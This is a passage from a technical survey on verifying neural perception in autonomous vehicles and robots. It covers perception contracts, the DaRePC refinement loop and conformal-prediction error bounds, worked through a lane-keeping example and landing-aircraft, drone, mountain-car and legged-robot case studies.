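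Hsieh and colleagues solved this by requiring only that the tracking error stay below 1.27. This removed the poor cells around the centre but kept those where the car is near the edge and pointing outwards, and so really is in danger.

The new invariant does not remove the circular dependence, however, because it allows states that were not sampled. The tracking error here is the square root of the sum of the squared offset in metres and the squared heading in radians. A car at an offset of 1.1 metres with a heading of 20 degrees has a tracking error of about 1.15, which the invariant allows, but the samples stop at 15 degrees. The contract can therefore be used to prove that the car's tracking error stays below 1.27, but not that the car stays among the sampled states. A proof by induction would need an invariant that also limits the heading to the tested range.

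Hsieh and colleagues also ran 50 three-second simulated drives in which the controller received random estimates from M(x), and compared them with drives that used the real network. The tracking errors were similar on average, which suggests that M is a realistic model of the network but does not show that every real estimate lies in M(x).

### Learning a contract as a formula

A ball is a crude shape for the set of tolerable estimates, since a car can usually tolerate larger errors in one direction than in the other. Astorga and colleagues instead express the contract as a formula relating the true offset and heading to the estimated ones. They first label each sample as harmless or harmful by checking whether the car would keep its invariant if it acted on the estimate. They check all states with that true offset and heading, at every permitted speed. In one of their images, the network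 detects two lanes on a three-lane road. Acting on the resulting estimate keeps the invariant at low speed but breaks it at higher speed, so the contract must exclude that estimate.

Two programs, a learner and a teacher, produce the formula. The learner proposes a decision tree that accepts all the harmless samples and rejects the harmful ones. The teacher, an optimisation solver, searches for a pair of true and estimated values that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the learner adds the pair to the harmful samples and builds a new tree. The process ends when the teacher finds no such pair. Because the solver approximates some functions, it sometimes returns pairs that the tree already rejects. When it returns only these, Astorga and colleagues accept the contract, although they concede that this is not strictly a proof.

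One of the resulting contracts covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and pointing 6 to 9 degrees back towards it. It requires the sum of the offset error in metres and the heading error in radians to be below 0.415. Errors count as positive if they make the car seem less far left or less turned to the left than it is. If the sum is below 0.163, the heading error must also be below 0.132 radians, or about 7.6 degrees. Otherwise, the estimated heading must meet a further condition. The formula sets no limit on errors in the opposite direction, which make the car steer more sharply towards the centre.

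For the lane-keeping car, Astorga and colleagues used 24,144 samples divided into 40 regions of offset and heading. They relaxed the invariant so that the tracking error could rise as long as it stayed below 1. With this change, all the samples in 30 of the regions were harmless. For speeds between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, their method found a contract in each of the 40 regions. For the farm robot, with 7,733 samples, it found a contract in each of the 25 regions, 14 of which had only harmless samples.

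A region can have a contract that the network does not always meet. In 10 of the 40 lane-keeping regions, the contract had to exclude some of the network's estimates. Astorga and colleagues say that the car is not safe with its present network. When the car is at the edge of the road and facing outwards, the network often fails and the controller drives the car off the road. To apply their safety theorem, an engineer would also have to prove that the car never enters the regions where the network violates its contract.

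The contracts were tested on new images from 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds and 400 farm-robot runs of 10 seconds, all recorded on-policy, while the controller was driving. The lane-keeping contracts correctly classified estimates as harmless or harmful 99.89 per cent of the time in regions with only harmless samples, and 88.57 per cent of the time in the other regions. The figures for the farm robot were 100 and 99.49 per cent. These percentages measure how well the contracts separate harmless from harmful estimates. They are not rates of conformance, because they also count harmful estimates that the network produced and the contract correctly rejected.

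Astorga and colleagues compared their formulas with the balls used by Hsieh and colleagues on the lane-keeping car. On average, the balls contained 95 per cent of the harmless training samples in the safer regions but only 51 per cent in the others. The formulas contained almost all the harmless samples in both groups of regions. Computing the formulas took about 95 seconds per region, compared with 5 seconds for the balls.

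### Fitting a contract to measured errors

Li and colleagues start from the measured errors instead. Their algorithm, DaRePC ("data and requirement guided perception contract"), fits M to samples and checks whether the contract system meets the requirement. If it does not, the algorithm excludes some of the environments.

The fitting step is called LearnContract. The engineer chooses a target conformance p, a tolerance ε and a small probability δ of being wrong. The number of samples is then

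n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

LearnContract draws n states from the tested region and n environments from the current set, and runs the real perception code on each pair. A regression through the estimates gives the centre of M(x). A second regression, on the distances between the estimates and this centre, gives a state-dependent radius large enough to contain a fraction p + ε of the samples. For the landing aircraft, Li and colleagues chose p = 90 per cent, ε = 1 per cent and δ = 0.1 per cent. The formula for n then gives about 34,500 samples, which they rounded up to 40,000.

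The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured fraction is likely to be from the true one. The inequality applies to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, but LearnContract uses the same samples to choose the contract and to measure its conformance. With 40,000 samples and a simple regression, the effect of this reuse is probably small, but the stated confidence would require fresh samples.

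### The refinement loop

DaRePC begins with the full set of environments, a contract fitted to them, and a list that contains the whole set of initial states. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a set of initial states from the list and compute which states the contract system can reach from it.
2. If the reachable states meet the requirement at every time step, this set is finished.
3. If at some time step all of them violate the requirement, stop and report the set and the current environments as a counterexample.
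4. If only some of them violate it, split the set in two and put both halves on the list. Remove some environments and fit a new contract to the rest.

The algorithm succeeds when the list is empty. Splitting the initial states helps because reachability software is more accurate for small sets. Removing environments reduces the variation in the estimates, so the new contract can be narrower. Li and colleagues remove environments in which the estimates were far from the truth, and always keep a nominal environment in which the vehicle is known to succeed from at least one initial state.

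The tested region is a parameter that stays fixed throughout the loop. DaRePC computes the reachable states in every round, but only to compare them with the requirement, whereas a fixed-point method would use them to choose where to sample next. If the aircraft can reach only a narrow corridor, LearnContract still fits M to the whole tested region, and large errors far from the corridor can affect the fit. The loop does not enlarge a region that is too small, so the engineer has to confirm afterwards that the final reachable set lies inside the tested region, as the induction assumes.

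The printed algorithm also needs a final check. Suppose one half of the initial states passes in the third round and the other half forces a new contract in the fourth. The algorithm does not return to the first half, so it has proved that half safe only for the old contract. That proof still holds if the new M(x) lies inside the old one at every state, but this is not guaranteed, because a new regression can shift the centre. Recomputing the reachable set from all the initial states with the final contract removes the problem. Li and colleagues show such a set for the landing aircraft, and it meets the requirement.

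### When the loop terminates

Li and colleagues prove that DaRePC always ends with either a contract or a counterexample, under several conditions:

- The real estimates always lie in M(x).
- As the environments shrink towards the nominal one, M(x) shrinks towards the single estimate that the network gives there.
- As the initial states and environments shrink to single points, the computed reachable set shrinks to a single trajectory.
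- The real system either meets the requirement with some margin or violates it with some margin.

After enough rounds, the reachable set fits within the margin, and the algorithm can decide. Without the margin, a trajectory that just touches the boundary would keep the loop running forever.

The condition on M is the hardest to satisfy. When only one environment is left, the weather no longer causes variation, but the regression may still fit the network's estimates poorly. If it does, M(x) keeps a positive radius however many environments the algorithm removes. Li and colleagues tested the condition on 80,000 landing samples by removing environments three times and then three more times, which left 71,215 and 62,638 samples. Each new contract lay inside the previous one and contained the estimate for the nominal environment. Measured conformance rose from 85.9 to 87.5 and then 89.1 per cent.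 These three contracts cannot show that the radius would shrink to zero.

Even if the procedure terminates with a successful proof, the proof might cover only clear weather at midday, because the theorem allows the set of approved environments to shrink to a small neighbourhood of the nominal one.

### The landing aircraft and the racing drone

The landing system finds specific points on the runway in each camera image with a neural network, and calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The requirement is a series of boxes that get smaller towards the runway. Li and colleagues varied the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of a spotlight that simulated the sun. The drone has to fly through a series of gates in a simulated laboratory with varying light and fog.

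| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements | 12 | 23 |
| Target conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Measured conformance | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance along simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in approved environments | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Flights inside the computed reachable set | 29 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in other environments | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

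The approved environments for the landing aircraft form an irregular shape. DaRePC removed many environments with very dim or very bright ambient light, as well as a patch where ambient light was near normal but sun glare hid the runway points. At the same sun angles, it kept some environments with dim ambient light because the sun made up for it. An engineer who specified a simple range of brightness would probably have missed both patches. The drone's approved environments form a rough ball around clear air and full light.

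These landings started from a box 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high. When Li and colleagues enlarged the box to 30 metres long and 40 metres high, DaRePC returned a counterexample after splitting the initial states five times and shrinking the environments eight times. All 30 simulated landings from that counterexample violated the requirement. The simulations matter because the algorithm's reasoning about counterexamples also assumes full conformance. If the real aircraft can leave the computed reachable set, it might be safe even if the whole set is unsafe.

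### What the percentages leave unproved

For the drone, more than a quarter of the sampled estimates fell outside M(x), so Proposition 1 does not extend the safety proof from the contract system to the real drone.

Conformance is also an average over states and environments, so it does not show where the misses occur. If the landing samples were spread evenly along the 2.3-kilometre approach, the 7.6 per cent that missed the contract could be scattered along the whole approach or could all come from the last 175 metres, where the aircraft has the least room to recover. The percentage also does not limit how wrong those estimates are, because the fitted radius depends on how many samples lie outside it and hardly at all on how far outside they lie.

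Conformance was higher along the simulated flights than in the original samples, probably because the controllers kept the vehicles near their reference paths, where perception works better. This is encouraging, but the higher figure is specific to these controllers.

The simulated flights are more direct evidence of safety, but there are few of them. If one flight in ten were unsafe, there would still be a 4 per cent chance of 30 safe landings in a row and a 12 per cent chance of 20 safe drone flights. The flights in the removed environments show that most of those environments are dangerous, but two of the ten landings there were safe, so DaRePC may also have removed some safe environments.

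### Contracts that prove convergence

DaRePC proves that a vehicle stays within limits, but not that it returns to its path after a disturbance. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adds this second guarantee using a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far each state is from the system's desired motion. If V keeps falling fast enough until the state enters a target set, the system converges to that set.

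A Lyapunov perception contract must contain the real estimates, as before, and V must decrease at every state outside the target set for every estimate the contract allows. In the running example, |x| can serve as V. With the worst errors and disturbances, the next offset is at most 0.7·|x| + 0.15, which is less than |x| whenever |x| is above 0.5. The induction lacked this kind of argument, which shows that a car starting anywhere in the tested region keeps approaching the band within 0.5 of the centre if it is not already there.

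DaReLPC, the algorithm for finding such contracts, fits M in the same way as DaRePC. It then divides the region of interest into a fine grid and calculates an upper bound on the rate of change of V in each cell. If the bound is zero or positive in any cell outside the target set, the algorithm removes some environments and fits a new contract. Because it checks V at every state of the region, it does not need to split the initial states or follow trajectories. The remaining environments form an operating design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work.

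Li and colleagues applied this to a landing aircraft whose camera estimates only its position, while onboard sensors measure its orientation. The target set keeps the aircraft within 3.6 metres of its reference path. They used simulator images with varying light and sun angle, and Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare with varying light and snow. For both kinds of image, the algorithm found a contract and a set of environments in which the calculation shows convergence. These sets are again irregularly shaped, so a separate limit for each condition would not describe them.

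The result is weak for a landing that lasts 230 seconds, because the check only requires V to fall by at least 0.001 per second outside the target set. An aircraft that is 10 metres off its path but correctly oriented has V = 50, and V is 6.48 at the edge of the target set. At the guaranteed minimum rate, the aircraft would take about 12 hours to reach the target set. It may converge much faster in practice, but proving that it converges before touchdown would require a higher minimum rate.

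The circular dependence also remains. The definition requires conformance at every possible state, but the algorithm samples only a chosen region, because perception errors elsewhere may be too large for V to fall. An aircraft could leave that region while V is falling, for example by reducing its position error while tilting further. To rule this out, an engineer can look for a number c for which all states with V ≤ c lie inside the tested region. An aircraft that starts in one of these states will stay among them. In the running example, c = 1 works. As with DaRePC, the fitted contract contains only a chosen percentage of the estimates, so the convergence proof is complete only if the remaining estimates also conform.

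### Learning from failures

Other methods change the perception module or the controller when they find a failure. VerifAI, a toolkit released in 2019, searches simulations of the complete system for cases that violate the requirement. Hsieh and colleagues describe how engineers can add these cases to the training data and redesign the neural network. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, by Shromona Ghosh and colleagues (first version 2019), uses VerifAI to find failures. According to Astorga and colleagues, it then learns a simplified model of perception, called a surrogate, and synthesises a controller.

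These methods can repair a system that DaRePC would only label unsafe. If the network fails in low sun, DaRePC removes low sun from the approved environments, whereas retraining might make the network work there. The failures these methods find also come from states the current controller reaches, so the search concentrates on errors that matter.

Each repair, however, changes the system that was tested. A retrained network makes different errors, even at states where the old one was accurate, and a new controller may take the vehicle to untested states. If the search then finds no more failures, it may have missed the states where they occur. Engineers could combine the two approaches by repairing the system first, then keeping the network and controller unchanged while they measure conformance again and prove correctness for the new contract.

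### The weakest assumption about perception

The range from x − 1.8 to x + 1.8 in the running example came from the dynamics, the controller and the requirement, without data about the network. It is also the widest possible range, because if the estimate falls outside it, some disturbance can push the car past 1 at the next step. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues generate assumptions of this kind automatically. They call these assumptions weakest because they restrict the perception module only as much as the requirement makes necessary.

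Li and colleagues compare these assumptions with perception contracts and note that the assumptions are completely independent of the real perception module. An engineer can therefore derive an assumption before the network exists and use it to test several candidates, whereas DaRePC has to fit a new contract for each network. Păsăreanu and colleagues also model the system differently, as a set of discrete states with probabilities of moving between them. They used the approach to analyse an aircraft guided by TaxiNet, a neural network for taxiing.

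Astorga and colleagues point out that the widest set of tolerable estimates depends on every state the invariant allows and on the detailed behaviour of the controller, so a simple formula may not be able to express it. They therefore look for a smaller set that has a simple formula and still contains the harmless samples.

A weakest assumption also depends on the region in which the car must stay. If engineers had tested the perception map only up to an offset of 0.6, they could not check the assumption for the region up to 1, but they could require the car to stay within 0.6 instead. The error would then have to lie between x − 1 and x + 1. At the edge of this region, the assumption allows errors down to −0.4, and the measured bound is 0.34, so the perception map passes. For a region up to 0.4, the assumption allows errors only down to −0.2 at the edge, but the measured bound is 0.26, so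 the map fails. The smallest region that passes is 0.5, which is also the fixed point.

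## Probabilistic bounds calibrated on the controller's own trajectories

A finite number of tests cannot rule out an error that none of them produced, so engineers can bound the perception error only with some probability unless they assume more, such as a limit on how fast the error changes between samples. What that probability means for safety depends on whether they sampled single states or whole runs of the vehicle.

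### From single images to whole runs

Suppose a contract holds for 90 per cent of sampled states. If a run has 100 steps and each step satisfies the contract independently of the others, the probability that all 100 do is 0.9^100, or about 0.003 per cent.

Real errors are not independent, because consecutive images look alike, so we can infer very little from a per-image rate about how many runs conform throughout. Suppose 90 per cent of images conform. If the bad images all come from one run in ten, 90 per cent of runs conform throughout, but if every run is bad at one step in ten, no run does.

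The sampled states must also be distributed like the states the vehicle reaches. Sampling offsets evenly across a lane gives the edge as much weight as the centre, but a good controller rarely lets the vehicle reach the edge.

One remedy is to require a much higher conformance rate at each step. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. All 100 steps therefore conform with probability at least 95 per cent if each step fails with probability at most 0.05 per cent. This holds even when errors are correlated, but the union bound counts a run once for every bad step in it, which makes the error bounds wide. Treating each run as one sample and recording only its worst error avoids this double counting.

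### Conformal prediction

Suppose engineers record 199 runs and sort the worst perception errors from each run. Conformal prediction takes the 190th smallest as the bound. The worst error of a new run is then at or below the bound with probability at least 95 per cent.

The proof uses only ranks. If the 200 runs, including the new one, are exchangeable, the new run is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. With probability 190/200 it is among the 190 smallest, and in that case it cannot exceed the 190th smallest of the others. For N runs besides the new one and an allowed failure probability δ, the position in the sorted list is (N + 1)·(1 − δ), rounded up. The proof requires no assumption about the camera, the neural network or the distribution of the errors.

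If the position lies beyond the end of the list, the bound is infinite. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the minimum number of runs as (1 − δ)/δ, which is 19 for a 95 per cent guarantee and 99,999 for a 99.999 per cent guarantee.

Runs are exchangeable if their order does not affect their joint probability. Independent runs are exchangeable if they have the same controller, the same conditions and starting states drawn from the same distribution. The steps within a run are not exchangeable, because the vehicle is in different places at the beginning and the end. Runs recorded while the weather gets steadily worse are not exchangeable either, because the new run comes from the worst end of the sequence.

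The 95 per cent coverage is an average over all possible calibration sets, so the true coverage with one particular set can be somewhat higher or lower. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that the true coverage follows a Beta distribution when the runs are independent and no scores are tied. With 1,500 calibration runs, its standard deviation is about 0.6 percentage points. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses this distribution to choose the size of the calibration set.

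Engineers can guard against an unlucky set of runs by raising the target. Lindemann and colleagues give a correction that adds √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) to it, where N is the number of runs and β is the accepted risk of drawing a bad set. For 1,500 runs and a risk of 1 per cent, the target rises from 95 to about 98.9 per cent. They also give a formula better suited to small failure probabilities, which raises it only to about 97.4 per cent.

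### A separate bound for each region

A single bound for the whole run is valid but wasteful. If the camera does badly in one corner of a track, the reachability calculation has to assume equally bad estimates everywhere else. Waite and colleagues therefore introduced state-dependent conformal prediction in February 2025. Yuang Geng, Thomas Waite and others extended it that December in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. The method works as follows:

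1. Record trajectories on-policy, with the controller to be verified. Draw the starting states independently from a fixed distribution, and record the true states alongside the estimates.
2. Divide the state space into M regions.
3. For each trajectory and each region, find the worst perception error while the vehicle was in that region, including any return visits.
4. For each region, apply conformal prediction to these worst errors. Region i gets its own allowed failure probability α_i, and these probabilities add up to the total α.
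5. Compute the reachable sets, using each region's bound whenever the state is in that region.

A trajectory that never enters a region cannot break its bound, so engineers can leave it out of that region's list.

By the union bound, a new trajectory breaks at least one of the regional bounds with probability at most α. Summing over regions instead of time steps makes the result much less conservative. If α is 5 per cent and there are seven regions, each regional bound may fail with probability 0.71 per cent, and each region needs at least 139 trajectories for its bound to be finite. Dividing the 5 per cent among 90 time steps would require at least 1,799 trajectories.

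Waite and colleagues gave every region the same failure probability. The extended version can shift some of that probability from regions with small errors, where the bound barely rises, to regions with large errors, where accepting a little more risk may lower the bound considerably.

*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) covers robots that follow a leader by camera, where perception errors also vary with the state. The errors are small when the leader is near the centre of the image and grow towards the edge, so the method uses wider bounds there.

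### Why the proof is not circular

Let H(x) be the error bound of the region that contains the state x. The theorem of Waite and colleagues assumes that, with probability at least 1 − α, the perception error at every step of a new trajectory is at most H(x) for the state x at that step. Under this assumption, the trajectory stays inside the computed reachable sets with probability at least 1 − α.

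The guarantee for trajectories follows from the error bound without further statistics. If a trajectory first leaves the computed sets at step k, at least one error before step k must have exceeded H, because the sets account for every error up to H. The probability of such an error is at most α, so the probability that a trajectory leaves the sets is also at most α.

The separate coverage premise in Proposition 1 of Li and colleagues is unnecessary here, because the engineers calibrate the event "every error on this trajectory is within its bound" directly, by running the real loop. If one error pushes the car to a place where the next error is larger, the recorded trajectory contains both errors. If errors grew this way on a large share of the trajectories, the calibrated bounds would become very large. The reachable sets would then still be correct, but too big to prove anything.

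A single bound for the whole trajectory would remove the circularity just as well. The regions only make the reachable sets smaller.

Perception with memory, such as a particle filter, complicated the induction over time, but calibrating on trajectories also handles this case. The recorded worst errors include the effect of each trajectory's history, so the theorem allows any correlation between errors along a trajectory.

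### The mountain car and the racing car

Both papers compare the regional bounds with a 2024 method by Matthew Cleaveland and colleagues, which also calibrates on whole trajectories but has an error bound that varies with time. That method suits errors that depend on how long the vehicle has been running, whereas a camera's errors usually depend more on where the vehicle is.

The mountain car has too little power to drive straight up a hill, so it must first roll back up the opposite slope to gain speed. A neural network estimates the car's position from greyscale images of 400 by 600 pixels, while the controller, another neural network, receives the true velocity. The researchers simulated 4,000 trajectories of 90 steps, using 2,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing.

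The racing car is a simulated one-tenth-scale model that takes a corner between walls. A neural network and a particle filter estimate its heading and distance from a reference path, using 21 laser range measurements at each step. The controller always steers at its limit of 15 degrees, to one side or the other. Each of the 4,000 trajectories has 50 steps and lasts five seconds.

The table compares the versions with the smallest total set size, all at a target of 95 per cent. For the mountain car, set size is the sum of the widths of the position intervals over all steps. For the racing car, it is the total area of the position sets.

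| | Mountain car, regional | Mountain car, time-based | Racing car, regional | Racing car, time-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total set size | 4.360 | 5.508 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Largest set at any step | 0.115 | 0.177 | – | – |
| Verified distance from wall | – | – | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Test runs within error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours | 213 hours | 196 hours |

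For the mountain car, regional bounds reduced the total set size by about 21 per cent, but the calculation took five times as long because it branches where a set overlaps several regions. The racing car's sets shrank by only half a per cent, and the verified distance from the wall grew by about a centimetre. Most of the branching for the racing car comes from the controller's abrupt steering, so the regions added little computing time.

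The February paper reported a larger advantage, with a largest set of 0.115 against 0.225 for the time-based method. The time-based method used 100 trajectories in that comparison to choose how its bound varies over time. Its largest set shrank to 0.177 when it used 200.

The coverage figures are consistent with the theory. Coverage of 94.2 per cent on 2,000 test runs is within the variation expected from the two random samples. The regional bounds for the racing car covered more runs than the target required, which the researchers attribute to the union bound. For the mountain car, coverage was close to the target, which suggests that few runs broke the bounds of more than one region.

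### Choosing the regions

Set size depends heavily on the number and placement of the regions. With only two regions, the mountain car's total set size was at least 9.5, far larger than with the time-based method, and the regional bounds gave a smaller total only with four or more regions. In the February paper, the largest set was 0.203 with seven regions of equal width and 0.115 with seven optimised regions.

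A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries. It starts with 1,000 random divisions of the state space into boxes, keeps the better half, and replaces the rest by combining and randomly altering those it kept. After 100 generations it returns the best division. A division scores well if the error bounds are small in frequently visited regions and early in the run, since early errors have more time to build up in the reachable sets. In the February paper, giving early steps more weight reduced the largest reachable set for seven regions from 0.145 to 0.115.

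If the algorithm used the calibration trajectories for this search, the guarantee would no longer hold. The algorithm could place boundaries so that the largest errors fell just outside each region's calibrated bound, which would then be too small for new trajectories. An exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues covers a simpler case, in which the 95 per cent guarantee fails because someone calibrates two prediction models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration data.

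The formal definition of the optimisation problem uses one dataset to determine both the regions and the error bounds, but the experiments used separate trajectories for each. For the mountain car, 500 trajectories determined the regions and the other 1,500 determined the error bounds. For the racing car, the split was 1,000 and 1,000.

A milder form of selection remains, because Geng and colleagues calibrated 12 versions of the mountain-car bounds on the same 1,500 trajectories. The version with the smallest sets may have come out smallest partly by luck, though its coverage of 95.2 per cent on fresh trajectories suggests that the effect was small. The risk is greater for an engineer who redraws the regions every time a safety proof fails and recalibrates on the same data. Calibrating the final version on new trajectories would remove this risk.

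### Regions without data

The racing car's best division has four cuts in one direction and three in the other, which makes 20 boxes, but only nine contain recorded states. The reachable sets may still overlap an empty box, because they include states that the real car rarely or never visits. Geng and colleagues therefore merge each empty box with the neighbouring box that has the lowest error bound.

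This looks like the unjustified extrapolation that the induction had to exclude, and for a firm guarantee it would be. Here the running example shows why it does little harm. Suppose engineers have no firm error bound but record 199 drives of 50 steps, each starting at a random offset of up to 0.3. No drive passes an offset of 0.4, and the 190th smallest worst error is 0.25. An offset of x can then grow to at most

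0.5·x + 0.5·0.25 + 0.1

at the next step. Starting from 0.3, this limit rises to 0.375, then to 0.4125, and eventually approaches 0.45. The calculation has entered a region beyond 0.4 where the engineers have no data.

If they also use 0.25 as the error bound in the larger region, they can conclude that the car stays within 0.45 for 50 steps with probability at least 95 per cent. Extending the region does not change the worst error of any recorded drive, so the calibrated bound is still 0.25. This does not show that the camera is accurate at 0.42. The new drive probably won't go there, because it would be the only one of 200 exchangeable drives to do so, and the probability of that is at most 1 in 200.

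Choosing the neighbour after looking at the calibration data adds a small risk of the same kind. With 1,000 calibration trajectories and 11 empty boxes, the probability that a new trajectory enters a box that all the others missed is at most 11/1,001, or about 1.1 per cent. The borrowed bounds are safe only because the new trajectory comes from the same distribution as the calibration trajectories, and a different controller might drive into the empty boxes.

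### One distribution of starting states

The guarantee holds on average over starting states, so it may be weaker for some than for others. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a similar example, in which a 95 per cent interval covers too few cases in one part of the population and too many in another. Lindemann and colleagues note that no method can guarantee the same coverage for every individual input without further assumptions.

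This affects the mountain-car results. The calibration trajectories start at positions between −0.55 and −0.45, but the February paper's main comparison computes set sizes only for starts between −0.51 and −0.49, a fifth of that range. The December paper describes 200 starting intervals of width 0.0001, which add up to the same fraction. If all the failing trajectories started in that fifth, an overall failure rate of 5 per cent would mean a rate of 25 per cent there. Engineers could avoid this by calibrating only on trajectories that start in the narrower range. About 300 of the 1,500 should start there, and each of the seven regions needs only 139. The February paper also plots reachable sets for the whole range, and they are narrower than the time-based ones at every step.

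The conditions must also stay the same. The researchers trained the mountain car's perception network on images with varying contrast, then blurred the images when they recorded trajectories. The bounds held despite this shift because the calibration and test images had the same blur. If the images became more blurred after calibration, the guarantee would no longer apply.

The conclusion also holds only up to the last recorded step. In the running example, the computed offset never exceeds 0.45 however long the calculation continues, so with a firm error bound the car would be safe indefinitely. With the calibrated bound, the conclusion stops at step 50, because the engineers did not record the errors after that step.

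### Counting safe runs instead

Engineers who need only the probability that a given controller is safe can estimate it by counting failures. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this for a finished controller. After N runs with k failures, it describes the probability of a safe run with a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. If 2,000 runs were all safe, the probability of a safe run would be at least 99.85 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

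This figure is much higher than the 95 per cent from the reachability calculation, and it requires no model of the dynamics. The reachable sets, however, also show how close the vehicle can come to a wall at each step. Engineers can recompute them with a larger error in one region to find out where a better camera would help most. Both methods cover only the controller and the starting states that produced the runs.

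### Data from another controller

Waite and colleagues left the use of off-policy data, recorded with a different, exploratory controller, to future work. They also left open what they call the off-model problem, how to extend a guarantee from a simulator or laboratory to the deployed system. The trajectories in the December paper still all come from the controller being verified.

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) addresses a related problem by reweighting old data to match the distribution that an updated policy produces, provided that the shift can be quantified. Reweighting works if the old policy sometimes took the actions that the new one takes. The controllers in this report always compute the same command from the same estimate, so where the old and new controllers compute different commands, the old data contain no examples of the new command at that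 estimate.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses calibration data from a safe policy to decide how far an untested policy may depart from it. Its experiments include question answering and biomolecular engineering. For vehicles, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add a margin to the old controller's bound to account for the change to a new controller.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues adapt a safety guarantee to test conditions that differ from those in the original data. They model the system as discrete states, with each transition probability known only to lie within an interval. Their test cases include a mountain car.

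## Keeping a bound valid when the controller is changed

The calibrated bounds in the previous section hold for the controller in use when engineers recorded the data, but controllers rarely stay the same for long. The guarantee can remain valid after a change if the bound covers every controller from the start, or if the engineer enlarges the bound at each change.

### Gentler steering in the running example

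So far the controller has corrected half of the estimated offset at each step. Replace the factor 0.5 with k. (In earlier sections k counted time steps. Here n counts them.)

x(n+1) = x(n) − k·y(n) + w(n)

For k between 0 and 1, a car at offset x in the tested region has a next offset of at most

(1 − k)·|x| + k·(0.1 + 0.4·|x|) + 0.1 = (1 − 0.6·k)·|x| + 0.1·k + 0.1.

The smallest invariant interval is the one where this equals |x|, which gives a radius of

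1/6 + 1/(6·k).

For k = 0.5 the radius is 0.5, as before. At k = 0.2 it is exactly 1, the edge of the tested region, so the proof still holds, but with no margin. At k = 0.15 it is 1.28, which is outside the tested region. With the worst errors and disturbances, a car that starts at the centre leaves the tested region at the 17th step, and the tested bound on perception error no longer applies after that. The camera and the neural network have not changed, but the gentler controller corrects disturbances too slowly to keep the car in the region where engineers tested them.

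An engineer who recomputes the invariant interval from the full contract will notice this, but the mistake is easier to make with a summary such as "the error never exceeds 0.3", which is true for k = 0.5. If the error stayed below 0.3 after k changed, the car would stay within 0.3 + 0.1/k of the centre.

| k | Radius if the error stays below 0.3 | Radius from the full contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
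| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.97 | 1.28 (outside the tested region) |

With the old summary, k = 0.15 looks safe. But the summary is already wrong at k = 0.3, even though the car is still inside the tested region. The car can now reach an offset of 0.72, where the error can be 0.39.

Sharper steering can also fail. Above k = 1 the car overshoots the centre, and above about k = 1.27 no interval inside the tested region is invariant. At k = 1.5 a car can go from the centre to beyond 1 in four steps.

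### A safety margin that causes the failure

A more cautious controller can also invalidate the bound. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an extreme case in their 2026 paper on learned models of the dynamics. The system has one state variable x, which must not fall below 0, and one command u. According to the learned model, x changes at the rate u, but it actually changes at the rate −(1 + x)·u, so the model has the direction wrong.

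During calibration, the controller holds u at −0.3 for two units of time, from starting points between 0 and 1. The real x rises and every run is safe. In 90 per cent of runs, the worst model error stays below about 1.34. The engineer then designs a controller with a margin of that size. According to the model, x is about to fall, so the new controller commands a strongly positive u to push it up. In reality this pushes x down, and every run leaves the safe set. The model error is proportional to the size of the command, so it also exceeds 1.34 in every run, and the bound's coverage drops from 90 per cent to zero.

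The wrong sign makes the example severe, but the sequence of events is the normal one.

### Calibrating on rooms instead of runs

Dixit and colleagues remove the controller from the calibration. Their four-legged robot has to cross a room without hitting the chairs. A neural network, 3DETR, uses the depth camera's output to place boxes around the chairs, and a planner finds a route through the space outside the boxes.

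If engineers measure how far the chairs stick out of the boxes along the robot's own routes and enlarge the boxes to match, the enlargement may turn out to be too small. Larger boxes leave less free space, so the planner would choose other routes, and the chairs may stick out further when seen from those.

Dixit and colleagues treat a whole room as one sample. For each room, they compute the network's boxes from every state the robot could be in, and find the smallest enlargement q that makes the boxes contain every visible chair from all of those states. This number depends on the room and the network but not on the robot's route. They computed q for 400 simulated rooms and applied conformal prediction to the 400 values. In a new room from the same distribution, the resulting enlargement is sufficient from every state with probability at least 85 per cent. They chose the percentile so that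 this guarantee holds with 99 per cent confidence over the draw of the calibration rooms.

If the boxes contain the chairs as seen from every state, they contain them as seen from the states the robot visits, whatever its planner does. So any planner that keeps the robot out of space not confirmed as free avoids collisions with the same probability.

The guarantee also allows the robot to combine views. It starts with large boxes and, after each new image, keeps as occupied only the space inside both the old and the new boxes. When every view's boxes contain a chair, so does their overlap, and the free space grows quickly as the robot walks. A bound that held for 85 per cent of views would not justify this step, because a single bad view could permanently delete part of a chair from the map.

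In the running example, the corresponding bound is the worst error anywhere in the tested region, which is 0.5 for every k. Using this bound, an engineer can show that the car stays within 0.5 + 0.1/k of the centre. For k = 0.15 this is 1.17, so the check correctly fails.

### Chairs in simulation and in a real room

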